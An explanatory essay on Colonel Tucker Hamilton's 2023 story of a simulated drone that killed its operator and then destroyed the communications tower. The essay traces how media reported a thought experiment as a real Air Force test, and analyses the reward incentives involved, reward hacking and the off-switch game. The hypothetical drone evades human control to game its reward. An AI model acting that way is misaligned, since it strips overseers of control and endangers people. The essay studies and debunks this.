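# How Tucker Hamilton's Air Force AI-testing role made the rogue drone story credible

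## Who Hamilton was and what his posts covered

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a defence conference in London about a drone that killed the person supervising it. The speaker was Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the service's Chief of AI Test and Operations. The occasion was the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society (RAeS) held at its headquarters on 23 and 24 May for more than 200 delegates. In Hamilton's story the drone's software earned points for destroying missile sites, so when the human in charge refused permission to fire, it killed the human. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the refusals. Two of the Society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, presented this as a simulated test. On 1 June the passage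 spread online; the programmer Simon Willison (2023) was among those who quoted it that day. By 2 June an Air Force spokesperson had denied that any such simulation took place, and Hamilton had told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment. Both statements appear in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*

The dispute depends on the difference between a simulated test and a thought experiment. A simulated test runs actual software in a computer model of the world. People have to build both, and the run leaves records and results that others can ask to see. In a thought experiment, someone imagines a scenario and reasons through what would follow, without building or running anything, so the argument is the only thing left to examine. Both can point to the same danger, but only a simulated test can show that a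 particular system did a particular thing, since a thought experiment shows at most that a system might do it.

Reinforcement learning means training a system by giving it points, called the reward, for some outcomes, so that it learns whatever behaviour earns the most. The operator is the human who allows or forbids each of the drone's strikes. The drone's targets were surface-to-air missiles (SAMs), and its mission was the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means destroying or disabling the weapons that would otherwise shoot down friendly aircraft. SEAD was topical for this audience. Robinson and Bridgewater report that the deputy commander of NATO's Air Command had opened the summit by stressing how much it mattered in Ukraine.

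### From test pilot to AI director

Most of Hamilton's career had little to do with AI. According to a biography published for an event by AFCEA NOVA, a chapter of a military communications association, he earned a degree in aerospace engineering at the University of Colorado and later a master's in the same subject. He flew F-15C fighters from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, then served in Germany as an air liaison officer. In Afghanistan he helped set up the first squadron of MC-12W surveillance aircraft. After Test Pilot School he returned to Eglin as project pilot for eleven programmes, then moved to the F-35 programme office, where he managed test flying for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps.

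Hamilton's first large command began on 9 June 2017, when he took over the 461st Flight Test Squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California and, with it, the F-35 Integrated Test Force (Thuloweit, 2017, *New commander for Joint Strike Fighter squadron*). The force had more than 800 members, including service personnel, civil servants and contractors. He had left the post by June 2019.

Hamilton then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a fellowship, where he heard about the AI Accelerator that the university ran jointly with the Department of the Air Force, and applied to direct its military side. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* (2021) describes a unit of twelve active-duty troops and four reservists, attached to ten research projects that involved about 140 MIT researchers and students. The projects ranged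 from safe decision-making by autonomous systems to training schedules and language teaching. The unit also taught courses for generals and squadron commanders and was drafting guidance on how to buy machine learning.

Hamilton got the job because he qualified as a programme manager. He told the magazine that only "a handful of people" truly understood the field, and that the reservists who ran AI companies in civilian life understood the technology better than most people in the military could. He was a well-informed commander of specialists, but nothing in his published biographies shows him designing learning systems himself.

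### Two posts at Eglin

Hamilton took command of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin on 26 July 2022, an event King (2022) photographed for the base in *96th Operations Group change of command*. The group belongs to the 96th Test Wing and mainly tests weapons. According to *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*, a speaker profile from the conference organiser IDGA, it plans, carries out and reports on tests of conventional munitions on F-15, A-10 and F-16 jets and several kinds of helicopter. It also does development testing for special operations aircraft such as the CV-22 tiltrotor and the AC-130 gunship. All of these aircraft types carry crews. The group's work ranges from laboratory and ground tests to open-air flights. Under a later commander, it had 788 people in seven squadrons, according to Defence iQ's *Colonel Lee Bryant*.

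The AI post was a second title on top of that command. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a US National Academies committee on how the Air Force tests AI, describes a "dual-hat designation" in 2022 that made the commander of the 96th Operations Group also chief of AI test and operations for the Department of the Air Force's Chief Data and AI Office. The committee called this a positive and important step but said the chief lacked the authority to make the department-wide changes it thought AI testing needed. It found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had that authority, and it recommended giving the task to a general or a senior civilian.

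The Air Force appears to have published nothing on how many people worked for the chief of AI test, what budget the post had or which programmes reported to it. Its own magazine interviewed Hamilton about AI in early 2024, but even there, Eddins's introduction in *At Altitude* gives the title without describing the duties.

The committee described Hamilton as chief of AI test and operations for an office, a role he held in addition to his main job. At the summit his title was "the Chief of AI Test and Operations, USAF". A delegate could easily have taken that to mean he oversaw every AI test in the Air Force, which the committee's description does not support. The Air Force may also have had little of a testing system to oversee. In another chapter of the same study, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, the committee found that the department had not yet developed a standard,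 repeatable process for testing AI, and one speaker told its members, "We are not classically trained to do this".

### What had flown by May 2023

Three autonomy programmes regularly appear beside Hamilton's name, and a fourth, the AI dogfighting jet at Edwards, tends to get mixed in with them.

The oldest is Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's path with terrain data and, if a crash looks probable and the pilot isn't reacting, takes control and flies the aircraft back to safety. This saves pilots who have blacked out or become fixated on a target. The Air Force has used it since late 2014. Dyer (2019) reported in *Auto GCAS team presented with Collier Trophy* that it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by June 2019. Hamilton's best-documented involvement is with the F-35 version. His squadron at Edwards was flying the tests in November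 2018, and he told Casem (2018), in *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, that his colleagues had helped to bring it forward by about seven years. Robinson and Bridgewater instead connect him with the F-16 version. He did say that "we" had seen a need for that effort, but his own role in it is less well documented in public sources.

Auto GCAS gave Hamilton experience with software that overrules a human. He told the summit that pilots had resisted it for that reason. In 2018 he had also said that part of a flight tester's job was making sure the system "does no harm to the operator", meaning the pilot. But Auto GCAS is very different from the drone in the London story. It calculates a recovery from sensor readings and a map, and the Air Force's accounts of it include nothing about reward or learning from experience.

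VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model, is a project to convert six F-16s so that software can fly them while a pilot monitors from the cockpit. The War Zone described Hamilton as directly involved, and the base was promoting the project before his talk. But what he described in May 2023 can hardly have been a VENOM test, because the work had not progressed far enough. The U.S. Air Force's *Eglin steps up as proving ground for digital modernization effort*, an announcement about a planning event on 28 February 2023, says the conversion "will" happen. The first three jets reached Eglin on 1 April 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Three F-16s Arrive at Eglin, Ready to Be Modified*. The last of the six arrived a year later, and software first controlled one in the air in July 2026. Even the project's simulation work began only in 2024, according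 to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*.

The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, comes closer. It had arrived at Eglin in the second half of 2022, and on 25 July 2023, two months after the talk, AI software flew one for the first time, on a three-hour sortie over the Eglin range. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AI successfully pilots XQ-58 aircraft at Eglin* (2023) states that the laboratory led the flight and its own team wrote the algorithms. Hamilton appears in the announcement as a senior officer commenting on the result. The software had matured over "millions of hours" of detailed simulation, some of which must have been under way by May. So there really was a learning system training in simulation for a combat drone at Hamilton's base.

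Two things weaken the resemblance. The laboratory described training an agent to fly the aircraft safely and mentioned neither missile sites nor an operator who vetoes strikes. Hamilton also said in July that the sortie "officially enables the ability to develop" agents with air-to-air and air-to-surface skills, and hunting SAMs is an air-to-surface skill. If developing such agents was a next step in July, a finished simulated test of one in May or earlier looks less likely, though a press quotation can't rule out that someone had tried it in simulation.

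Eglin's new proving ground for autonomy, which the February event had promoted, had also not yet hosted an autonomous flight. The first took place on 20 July 2023, with a small drone called the Osprey MK III. In the modest exercise that DVIDS's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward* describes, engineers programmed the drone's software to fly it out of its permitted area, and each time a separate "watchdog" program intervened and sent the aircraft to a safe point.

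Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that Hamilton was involved in flight tests of "robot F-16s that are able to dogfight". The F-16 that AI was flying in those years was the X-62A VISTA, an experimental conversion based at Edwards. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024), reported from the base, covers the Secretary's flight in this jet in May 2024. Edwards has its own test wing, the 412th, and Hamilton had given up his command there about four years before the summit. The jet is connected to Eglin through the research laboratory, which used X-62A sorties to develop the software it later put on the Valkyrie. The plural "robot F-16s" seems to combine the one jet that AI could fly in California with the six that Eglin hoped to convert.

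In an episode of the aviation podcast Behind the Wings from after the July flight, Hamilton discussed a contest in which AI beat human pilots in a simulator. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run the contest. Hamilton talked about other people's experiments as well as his own, as anyone in his position would.

### What he could judge and what he could have seen

Hamilton had warned about AI in public before. In 2022, while he still ran the Accelerator, he gave an interview to the defence events company Defence iQ, published as *Interview with Director of the Department of the Airforce-Artificial Intelligence*. In lines that The War Zone later quoted, he called AI "a tool we must wield" and said it would be "our downfall" if handled badly. He also called it "very brittle", meaning easy to trick or manipulate, and wanted people to better understand why the software makes the decisions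 it does. He repeated the point about trickery in his London talk. The drone story describes a different kind of failure, in which nobody deceives the drone and it pursues the wrong goal very effectively.

If Hamilton considered an accident of this kind plausible, his judgement deserved a good deal of weight. He had spent years finding out how new aircraft and weapons go wrong, had helped put into service a system that takes the controls away from pilots, and had thought at MIT about how a military should adopt machine learning. His record gives less reason to rely on his judgement about how a particular reward would shape a particular trained system. That is a specialist's subject, and his degrees were in aerospace engineering.

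Hamilton's access matters more than his expertise in judging whether he had witnessed such an accident, and he had plenty of access. A simulated test needs no aircraft, so the lack of AI-flown jets at Eglin in May 2023 doesn't rule one out. The War Zone raised the possibility of an obscure, entirely virtual test at the base. As a test group commander who also held an AI title, Hamilton was among the people most likely to hear about such a test. But his position would also have brought him stories from laboratories, contractors and other conferences, and a listener who knew only his title couldn't tell whether he was describing a test at Eglin or repeating one of those stories.

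## How a conference story became a report of a real test

Robinson and Bridgewater had almost seventy speakers to cover and reached Hamilton late, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the military AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The question in a picture caption was whether an AI-enabled combat drone could turn on its creators. The editors then called Hamilton's talk perhaps one of the most fascinating of the event, gave his title, and connected him with Auto GCAS and "robot F-16s that are able to dogfight". They described the "simulated test" only after passing on his warning that AI is easy to trick and adding that it creates highly unexpected strategies. By then, anyone reading in order knew that the speaker was the Air Force's chief of AI test and worked with AI-flown jets, so it seemed plausible that he might have a strange result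 from a simulator.

The editors told the first half of the anecdote twice. They first wrote that training had "reinforced" the destruction of SAM sites, so the software decided that a human's "no-go" was interfering with its "higher mission" and attacked the operator. They then quoted Hamilton's looser, more vivid version, in which the operator sometimes said no, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The second half appears only as a quotation from Hamilton, who recalled warning the system against killing the operator ("You're gonna lose points if you do that"), after which it attacked the communication tower.

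The phrase "simulated test" is the editors' own, but Hamilton went further, talking as if he had taken part. He said "We were training it in simulation", and later "We trained the system". A few details hint that he was not describing a real test. He asked and answered his own questions ("So what did it do?") and switched to the present tense when he described the tower, though lecturers do this with true stories as well as invented ones. In the words the editors printed, he named no software, date, place or colleague, and never explained who "we" were. Neither Hamilton, as quoted, nor the editors, in their paraphrase, said that the Air Force ran the test.

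No recording or transcript of the talk appears to be public. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* cited a podcast from the Society alongside the written report, but the podcast is just Robinson and Bridgewater discussing their highlights. Journalists attended the conference, but none of the early articles quotes anyone else who heard Hamilton speak. So outsiders can't check whether he began with a word like "imagine" or "suppose". The editors probably got his words about right, since he later said that he "mis-spoke" and didn't complain that he was misquoted.

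The word "simulation" also caused confusion. According to Low (2023), some Twitter users soon suggested that the military might use the word for a purely hypothetical scenario. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, similarly took Hamilton to mean a BOGGSAT, a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table" who talk through a what-if, as he explained in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023).

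Robinson and Bridgewater's report contained clear examples of both software runs and invented scenarios. Before Hamilton's story, they described Gamebreaker, a DARPA project that paired a war game with AI and explored "200 quadrillion game states". Straight after it, they described, "on a similar note", an Air Force officer who was working on fictional stories about future operations to make decision-makers think. Hamilton's drone story was also an invented scenario, but the words "simulated test" made it sound like a software run.

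### From "we" to the Air Force

The passage began to circulate on 1 June, and much of what people saw was the editors' paraphrase. Willison quoted the paraphrase but not Hamilton's own words. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traced a tweet, shared hundreds of times, to a screenshot of the Society's report. Vice published its article that evening, and it drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to a fact-check by the British broadcaster Channel 4.

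Slashdot's discussion thread *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* (2023) preserves Vice's original opening. The early wording also survives in a log of changes to The Guardian's *AI-controlled US military drone ‘kills’ its operator in simulated test* (2023), and in the body of The War Zone's article, which its staff left in place below later updates. The surviving version of *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, from Task & Purpose, a site for military readers, dates from 2 June, so the article's first wording may have differed.

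| Outlet | How it introduced Hamilton | Who ran the test, in the outlet's words | Whom it mentions asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | Title in the first sentence, before his name; he "revealed" the test | "conducted by the U.S. Air Force" | The 96th Test Wing and the AI Accelerator |
| The Guardian | "an official said", with rank, name and title in the next sentence | "staged by the US military" | The RAeS and the Air Force |
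| The War Zone | An officer "helping to spearhead" the service's AI work "says" it | Unspecified | The Air Force and the 96th Test Wing |
| Task & Purpose | A "dispatch" from the summit first, then "said", with rank and title | "this Air Force exercise" | Nobody |

Three of the four outlets described the test as the Air Force's or the military's, though nobody at the Society had written that. Hamilton had said "we", and most people would take "we" from the Air Force's chief of AI test to mean the Air Force. The outlets printed this reasonable guess as fact, and readers couldn't tell that it was based on his job title and the word "we".

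Vice's choice of verb made this worse, because "revealed", unlike "said", implies that the claim is true and that the official was in a position to know it. The War Zone began with the more neutral "says", then wrote of Hamilton's "disclosure" of the test, which carries the same implication as "revealed". The Irish Times (2023) ran nearly the same text as the Guardian on 2 June, but wrote that the official "has claimed" it, which does not imply that the claim is true.

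News reports also attributed some of the editors' wording to Hamilton. Before recounting the anecdote, Robinson and Bridgewater had made the general remark, without quotation marks, that AI "creates highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal". Vice and the Guardian both quoted "highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal" as Hamilton's words, and the Guardian used them to describe what happened "in the simulated test". The editors had also introduced his closing line about ethics by calling the drone story "this example", which could refer to an imaginary case. The Guardian reported him as saying that "the test shows" the point about ethics, which implied that a test had taken place.

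As far as their articles show, none of the four outlets had a substantive answer from the Air Force when it first published, though Vice, the Guardian and The War Zone told readers they had asked. According to Vice, the Society said at some point before Hamilton's retraction that he had been describing a "simulated test", not a live one. That made clear that no real person had died, and at 8:37 that evening Vice put quotation marks around "Kills" in its headline. But the statement may also have sounded like confirmation that a simulation had been run, even though the Society's own editors had originally chosen the phrase "simulated test".

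The War Zone examined most closely whether such a test was likely. Its article cited Hamilton's command at Eglin, the base's work on drones and autonomy, the Valkyries there and his part in VENOM. It described him as "right in the thick of" the Air Force's work on these risks. When Air Force headquarters issued a first denial, the site questioned whether the press office there would know about every test at Eglin.

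This was a fair reason not to accept the denial as final straight away, but it was weak evidence that the test had happened, because everything on the list would have been equally true if Hamilton had been passing on a hypothetical. The site did list what outsiders didn't know, including when the test had taken place and in what kind of simulated environment. Answers to those questions would have been far better evidence than anything about Eglin.

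### A witness with a growing record

Hamilton's standing tended to rise as other outlets rewrote the story. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Air Force’s AI-Controlled Drone Test Goes Wildly Off the Rails* credited a "senior U.S. Air Force official" with revealing the incident. The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone ‘Killed’ Human Operator During Simulation Test* shortened his title to "USAF Chief", which sounds like the head of the whole service. Its first sentence claimed that the US Air Force itself had "warned military units" against relying heavily on autonomous weapons, whereas the Society's editors had reported only that a colonel cautioned a conference audience. Even Channel 4, which debunked the story, called him head of an "AI Test and Operations unit", though the AI post was only his second title.

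Retellings also made the evidence sound stronger. In Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator*, one simulated test became "several simulations". A subtler change appears in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), which reports that Hamilton "said he saw a simulated test". Robinson and Bridgewater had written that "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone tasked with a SEAD mission", where "saw" means only that this happened in the test. Someone retelling the story seems to have applied "saw" to Hamilton instead, making him an eyewitness in an article mainly about the Air Force's denial of the story.

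The clearest case of an inflated credential is in the Digby's Blog post *Air Force denies AI “killed” operators in simulation*, which credited Hamilton with helping to develop control systems for F-16s that had "successfully defeated a human adversary in five simulated dogfights". Those dogfights were the finale of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, in which eight teams entered AI pilots for a simulated F-16. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The simulation favoured the software by giving it exact information about its opponent's position.

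Hamilton had left Edwards for MIT by then, and nothing in his published biographies connects him with Heron's program. The blogger had probably read about robot F-16s that could dogfight, found the famous contest that an AI F-16 won, and conflated the two. Readers of that post would have thought Hamilton was one of the people behind the best-known military success of reinforcement learning. They would have assumed that he knew exactly how a drone's reward could go wrong and may well have seen it happen.

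### What a title does to belief

Hamilton's role made the story believable through what psychologists call source credibility, which is how much an audience believes a claim because of who makes it. They usually divide it into expertise, or whether the person knows the subject, and trustworthiness, or whether the person would tell the truth.

Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported the classic experiment in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave 61 Yale students an opinion questionnaire and, some days later, a booklet of four short articles. They varied the named source but kept the text the same. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students believed it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, others from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

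Hovland and Weiss then counted how many opinions moved towards an article's view and subtracted those that moved away. Across all four topics, the net shift was 23 per cent for the credible sources and about 7 per cent for the others. For the submarine article, it was 36 per cent when the text was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to *Pravda*. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist produced a slightly larger shift than *Fortune* magazine. Four weeks later the overall gap had closed. The students seemed to have remembered the arguments but stopped connecting them with their sources.

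Most later experiments found an effect in the same direction, but the results suggest it is modest. Wilson and Sherrell (1993) pooled them in *Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research* and found that changing the source accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in persuasion on average, and about 16 per cent when the experiments varied the source's expertise. These averages include only studies that found a significant effect, so the true figures are presumably lower.

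The submarine article is quite close to Hamilton's case, since both attached an impressive name to a technical claim about a weapon that readers couldn't check. His title therefore probably made people readier to believe him, but we don't know by how much, because nobody tested his story with and without it. The students in 1951 were judging what was technically possible, and an expert's opinion is good evidence about that, whereas the dispute over Hamilton was about whether a test had happened, which expertise alone can't settle. Hovland and Weiss also held their texts constant, but Hamilton's title changed the text itself once reporters took "we" to mean the Air Force.

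People are also less swayed by a title when they have other information to judge by. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that Hamilton was one of the rare insiders who "really gets it" on testing AI, but he still thought the story didn't sound accurate. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, asked "what actually happened?" Some Slashdot readers also doubted the story, though they had only Vice's text. One called it obviously made up, and another asked how anyone could tell what the AI's reasoning had been.

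### Skynet and the extinction warning

Hamilton's rank helped the story, and so did its resemblance to *The Terminator*, which nearly everyone who covered it mentioned. The Society's editors put Skynet in their heading, the Daily Beast ran its article under the label "Skynet is coming", and Task & Purpose adapted a speech from the film for its subheading. Stratton and Kehrt, writing for The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, recalled social media "awash in references to Skynet". The resemblance surely helps explain why people passed the story on, but it does much less to explain why they believed it, since sounding so much like a film ought to make a careful reader more suspicious.

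The timing also helped. On 30 May 2023, two days before the story broke, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many leading researchers. DroneDJ (2023) opened with that warning and continued, "And now, we are hearing about a test". Vice mentioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently told Congress that AI could "go quite wrong", and The War Zone mentioned an open letter from March. Scharre thought that a year earlier the story might have interested only "a few niche communities".

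Shanahan's explanation was that some people don't trust the US military with AI and that Hamilton's story confirmed their worst fears. His uniform could still have made him believable to them, because someone who expects the Air Force to hide its failures will take an Air Force officer very seriously when he appears to admit one.

All of this explains the size of the audience better than it explains why newsrooms reported a real test. Vice compared the danger Hamilton described to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003, in which an AI ordered to make paperclips seeks ever more resources and removes anyone who gets in its way. People had discussed the thought experiment for twenty years, but the claim on 1 June that it had come true in a simulator was new. One Slashdot commenter described the drone story as the paperclip scenario "proven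 correct by experiment". Channel 4 pointed out that Hamilton was the only source for the experiment's existence.

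## Whether the story made technical sense

The story is a claim about how reinforcement learning would make an armed drone behave. Readers could have checked much of it in June 2023 without relying on Hamilton's name and title or knowing anything about Eglin. What he described could happen only in a rather particular simulation, and under the kind of human control that the early reports described, the drone would have had nothing to gain from killing its operator.

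### What the simulation would have to contain

A learning system can act only on what its simulator contains. In a simulator for teaching a drone to hit missile sites, the operator might be just a line of code that returns "yes" or "no", which the drone would have no way to attack. Someone would have had to give the operator a position on the map that could be destroyed, and do the same for the communication tower. Military simulators often include friendly bases and vehicles that a stray weapon can damage, so this isn't far-fetched. But drone crews tend to work a long way from their targets. Robinson and Bridgewater note elsewhere in their report that crews for the RAF's new Protector drone will sit at a base in England.

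The drone also had to be free to attack both the operator and the tower. If its software released weapons only against objects it had classed as SAM sites, the operator would have been safe. Killing the operator or destroying the tower also had to stop the refusals while the exercise continued. If another operator had taken over, or the run had ended when the first one died, the drone would have gained nothing.

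The story also requires that the operator's "no" blocked the shot in the code. As Hamilton told it, the drone got its points for killing the threat. If it could have fired on a forbidden site and kept the points, its best strategy would have been to ignore the operator, which is much easier than killing one. Killing the operator makes sense only if the drone couldn't disobey a "no" but could prevent one from being sent.

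Finally, the drone had to try attacking the operator. A basic reinforcement learner tries actions, at first more or less at random, and repeats whatever leads to more points, rather than reasoning as Hamilton's phrase "the system started realising" suggests. In some training runs, it would have had to hit the operator by accident and then destroy sites that the operator would have forbidden. That could well happen over millions of runs with a short list of possible actions, but it might never happen if the operator was hundreds of miles from the missiles. A program that plans ahead using an accurate model of the simulator could find the strategy without first hitting the operator by accident, but the other conditions would still have to be met.

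### Ten missile sites

In a hypothetical example, ten SAM sites are worth one point each, and the operator forbids strikes on three of them. How many points the drone can earn depends on whether it may strike when the operator doesn't respond. A veto rule lets it strike unless the operator says no, while an approval rule requires the operator to say yes first.

| What the drone does | Points under a veto rule | Points under an approval rule |
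|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator throughout | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator first, with no penalty | 10 | 0 |
| Kills the operator first, with a penalty of 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Destroys the tower first, with no penalty | 10 | 0 |

Under the veto rule, killing the operator gains the drone three points, so any penalty above three deters it. But the penalty applies only to killing the operator. Destroying the tower silences the operator just as well, carries no penalty and still earns ten points. The second half of Hamilton's anecdote is therefore technically stronger than the first, because trainers who penalise one way of silencing the operator leave the others open.

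Neither attack makes sense under the approval rule, because nobody could approve a strike after it. The drone could collect its seven permitted points before attacking, but it would get the same seven by obeying. To earn more, it would have to forge a "yes", and the story includes no forgery.

Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave "the final go/no go", and Task & Purpose said a human would still need to approve each target. Both descriptions, like Hamilton's own line about the operator saying "yes, kill that threat", seem to mean that the drone needed approval to strike. Yet his drone attacks the tower to keep the operator from stopping it, which would help only if it could strike whenever the operator didn't object. Neither Hamilton, as quoted, nor the editors said that it could.

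The War Zone ran into the same problem. It asked whether, if the software needed human input before any lethal strike, someone had allowed it to rewrite its own parameters on the fly. The software wouldn't need to rewrite them under a veto rule, which would let it strike unless a human objected.

A designer could have decent reasons for choosing a veto rule. An enemy under attack will try to jam radio links, and a drone that must wait for a "yes" becomes useless once the link fails. So the missing detail isn't absurd, but it is the first thing anyone would need to know to repeat the test.

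Some readers also thought the scoring was too crude. *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, quoted a TechCrunch article that compared the scoring to giving a dog treats for biting while showing it only bad guys, which teaches the dog to bite everyone. The TechCrunch writer doubted that the military would train a drone this way.

Hamilton's scoring scheme is easy to improve, but fixing it completely is hard. One commenter on the blog proposed giving the drone more points for obeying a "no" than for destroying a site. At two points per obeyed refusal, the drone in the illustration would earn 13 points by behaving and 10 by killing the operator, so it would have no incentive to attack. But this would also reward the drone for proposing targets that the operator was sure to refuse. Another commenter wanted the operator to hand out the points, so the drone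 could earn none after killing the operator, but warned that "obvious" fixes often have consequences nobody has worked out.

### The missing safeguards

The War Zone also asked why the drone would merely "lose points" for attacking its own side. Designers could have ruled such attacks out, for instance by geofencing, which confines a vehicle or its weapons to a set area. The site further asked whether the test included a separate kill switch, or some way to shut off the drone's weapons, engine or sensors directly.

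Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, described the usual safeguard in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. He said aircraft designers always add a second computer, programmed with "old-style techniques", that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. The "watchdog" program on the small drone that flew at Eglin in July 2023 served much the same purpose.

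These are good reasons to doubt that a real armed drone would behave like Hamilton's, but they count for less against a simulated test. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and a researcher may leave the safeguards out to see what the software does without them. The Air Force had done something similar in flight in 2020, when it flew a U-2 spy plane with AI software that had no manual override. Fortune (2020) quoted a spokesman as saying this was deliberate, "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Leaving out the override was a much easier decision on a U-2, which carries no weapons, than it would be on an armed drone.

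The BBC also reported a suggestion from social media that any such experiment was more likely a planned scenario in which the drone wasn't learning. In that case, a simulation could really have been run, but the result would have shown only what the planners had written into it.

### What the specialists thought

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gave DefenseScoop the most specific technical objection. He said reinforcement learning systems do surprising things all the time, but usually because they take their instructions literally or find "hacks in their reward system", and rarely because they reach some higher understanding and turn on their controller. His example was a program that played Tetris badly but learned to pause just before the last block fell, so that it never lost.

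The best-known program to do this was not, strictly speaking, a reinforcement learner. It used a recording of a person's play to identify which numbers in the game's memory tended to rise, then searched for button presses that raised them. The example still fits, and it shows how much depends on the set-up. The program could pause the game only because the pause button was among those it could press. Likewise, Hamilton's drone could exploit its scoring only if someone had made the operator a possible target.

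Scharre objects mainly to the way Hamilton told the story. Without the word "realising", it describes a system that found a hack in its reward, which is the kind of thing Scharre said does happen. That is why he called the story "a good thought experiment".

Jack Shanahan went further and told DefenseScoop that it couldn't have happened, at least "the way it was described". He pointed to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review such systems. He said the review "would have caught anything like this". That is a reason to think no such drone would reach a squadron, but a weaker reason to think no simulator ever produced such a result, since people run simulations to find this kind of trouble. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the same when she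 first heard the story: "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation".

Once she knew the scenario was hypothetical, Probasco was glad that people like Hamilton worried about it. She connected it with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system do what its makers intend without harmful side effects. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office and had helped to revise Directive 3000.09, called the thought experiment an example of thinking through safety problems "even before a simulation". He had an obvious interest in presenting the affair kindly, but his point is fair, because thinking through a failure can be useful even if the failure is unlikely. Neither he nor Probasco was therefore vouching for how likely the scenario was.

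### How plausible is "plausible"?

When Hamilton withdrew the story, he said the Air Force had never run the experiment, but he still maintained that it wouldn't need to do so to see that what he had described was "a plausible outcome". Computer scientists had published an argument for a similar claim more than six years earlier.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, announce the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. Write U for the action's value to the human, which the robot may not know exactly. Acting at once is worth the average of U over all the possibilities, and switching off is worth zero. Waiting is worth U whenever the human lets the action go ahead and zero whenever the human stops it. The robot's incentive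 to leave the switch alone is the value of waiting minus the better of the alternatives:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The robot does best by waiting if Δ is positive, and by bypassing the human or switching itself off if Δ is negative.

In an invented example, the robot puts a 70 per cent chance on a strike being worth 1 and a 30 per cent chance on its being worth −2, perhaps because the site may be next to a hospital. Striking at once is worth 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1. If a human can tell which case is real and allows only the good strike, waiting is worth 0.7. The difference, Δ, is 0.6, so the robot gains by keeping its overseer.

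Hamilton's drone has no such uncertainty, because its reward makes every SAM site worth one point. The operator's refusals, which come three times in ten, therefore carry no information about whether a strike is a good idea and are only an obstacle to scoring. Waiting for approval earns an average of 0.7 points a site and bypassing the operator earns 1, which gives the totals of 7 and 10 in the earlier ten-site illustration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of its objective does best by waiting only if the human always chooses correctly by that objective. The drone's operator doesn't meet that condition, because every refusal is a mistake by the drone's scoring.

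Their remedy is to build robots that are uncertain about what people want and treat a human's "no" as evidence. But if the operator in the hospital example decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.05, and even the uncertain robot would do better to strike at once. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Too much uncertainty also makes a robot useless, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both were usually unrealistic.

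The game supports Hamilton on the incentive. Even without a simulation, it is clear that a system with a fixed score can gain by removing an overseer who sometimes blocks it. But in the game, the robot has a way around the human from the start, with no penalty for using it, and makes a single decision perfectly. The War Zone and Wright asked whether a drone would have a way around its operator and whether it would find one through training. "Plausible" fairly describes the outcome for a drone with a veto rule, an operator it can kill and no separate safeguards. Applying the word to a drone that the Air Force would actually arm requires an argument that Hamilton didn't give. The Society's account of his correction also mentioned "likely outcomes", which is even harder to defend.

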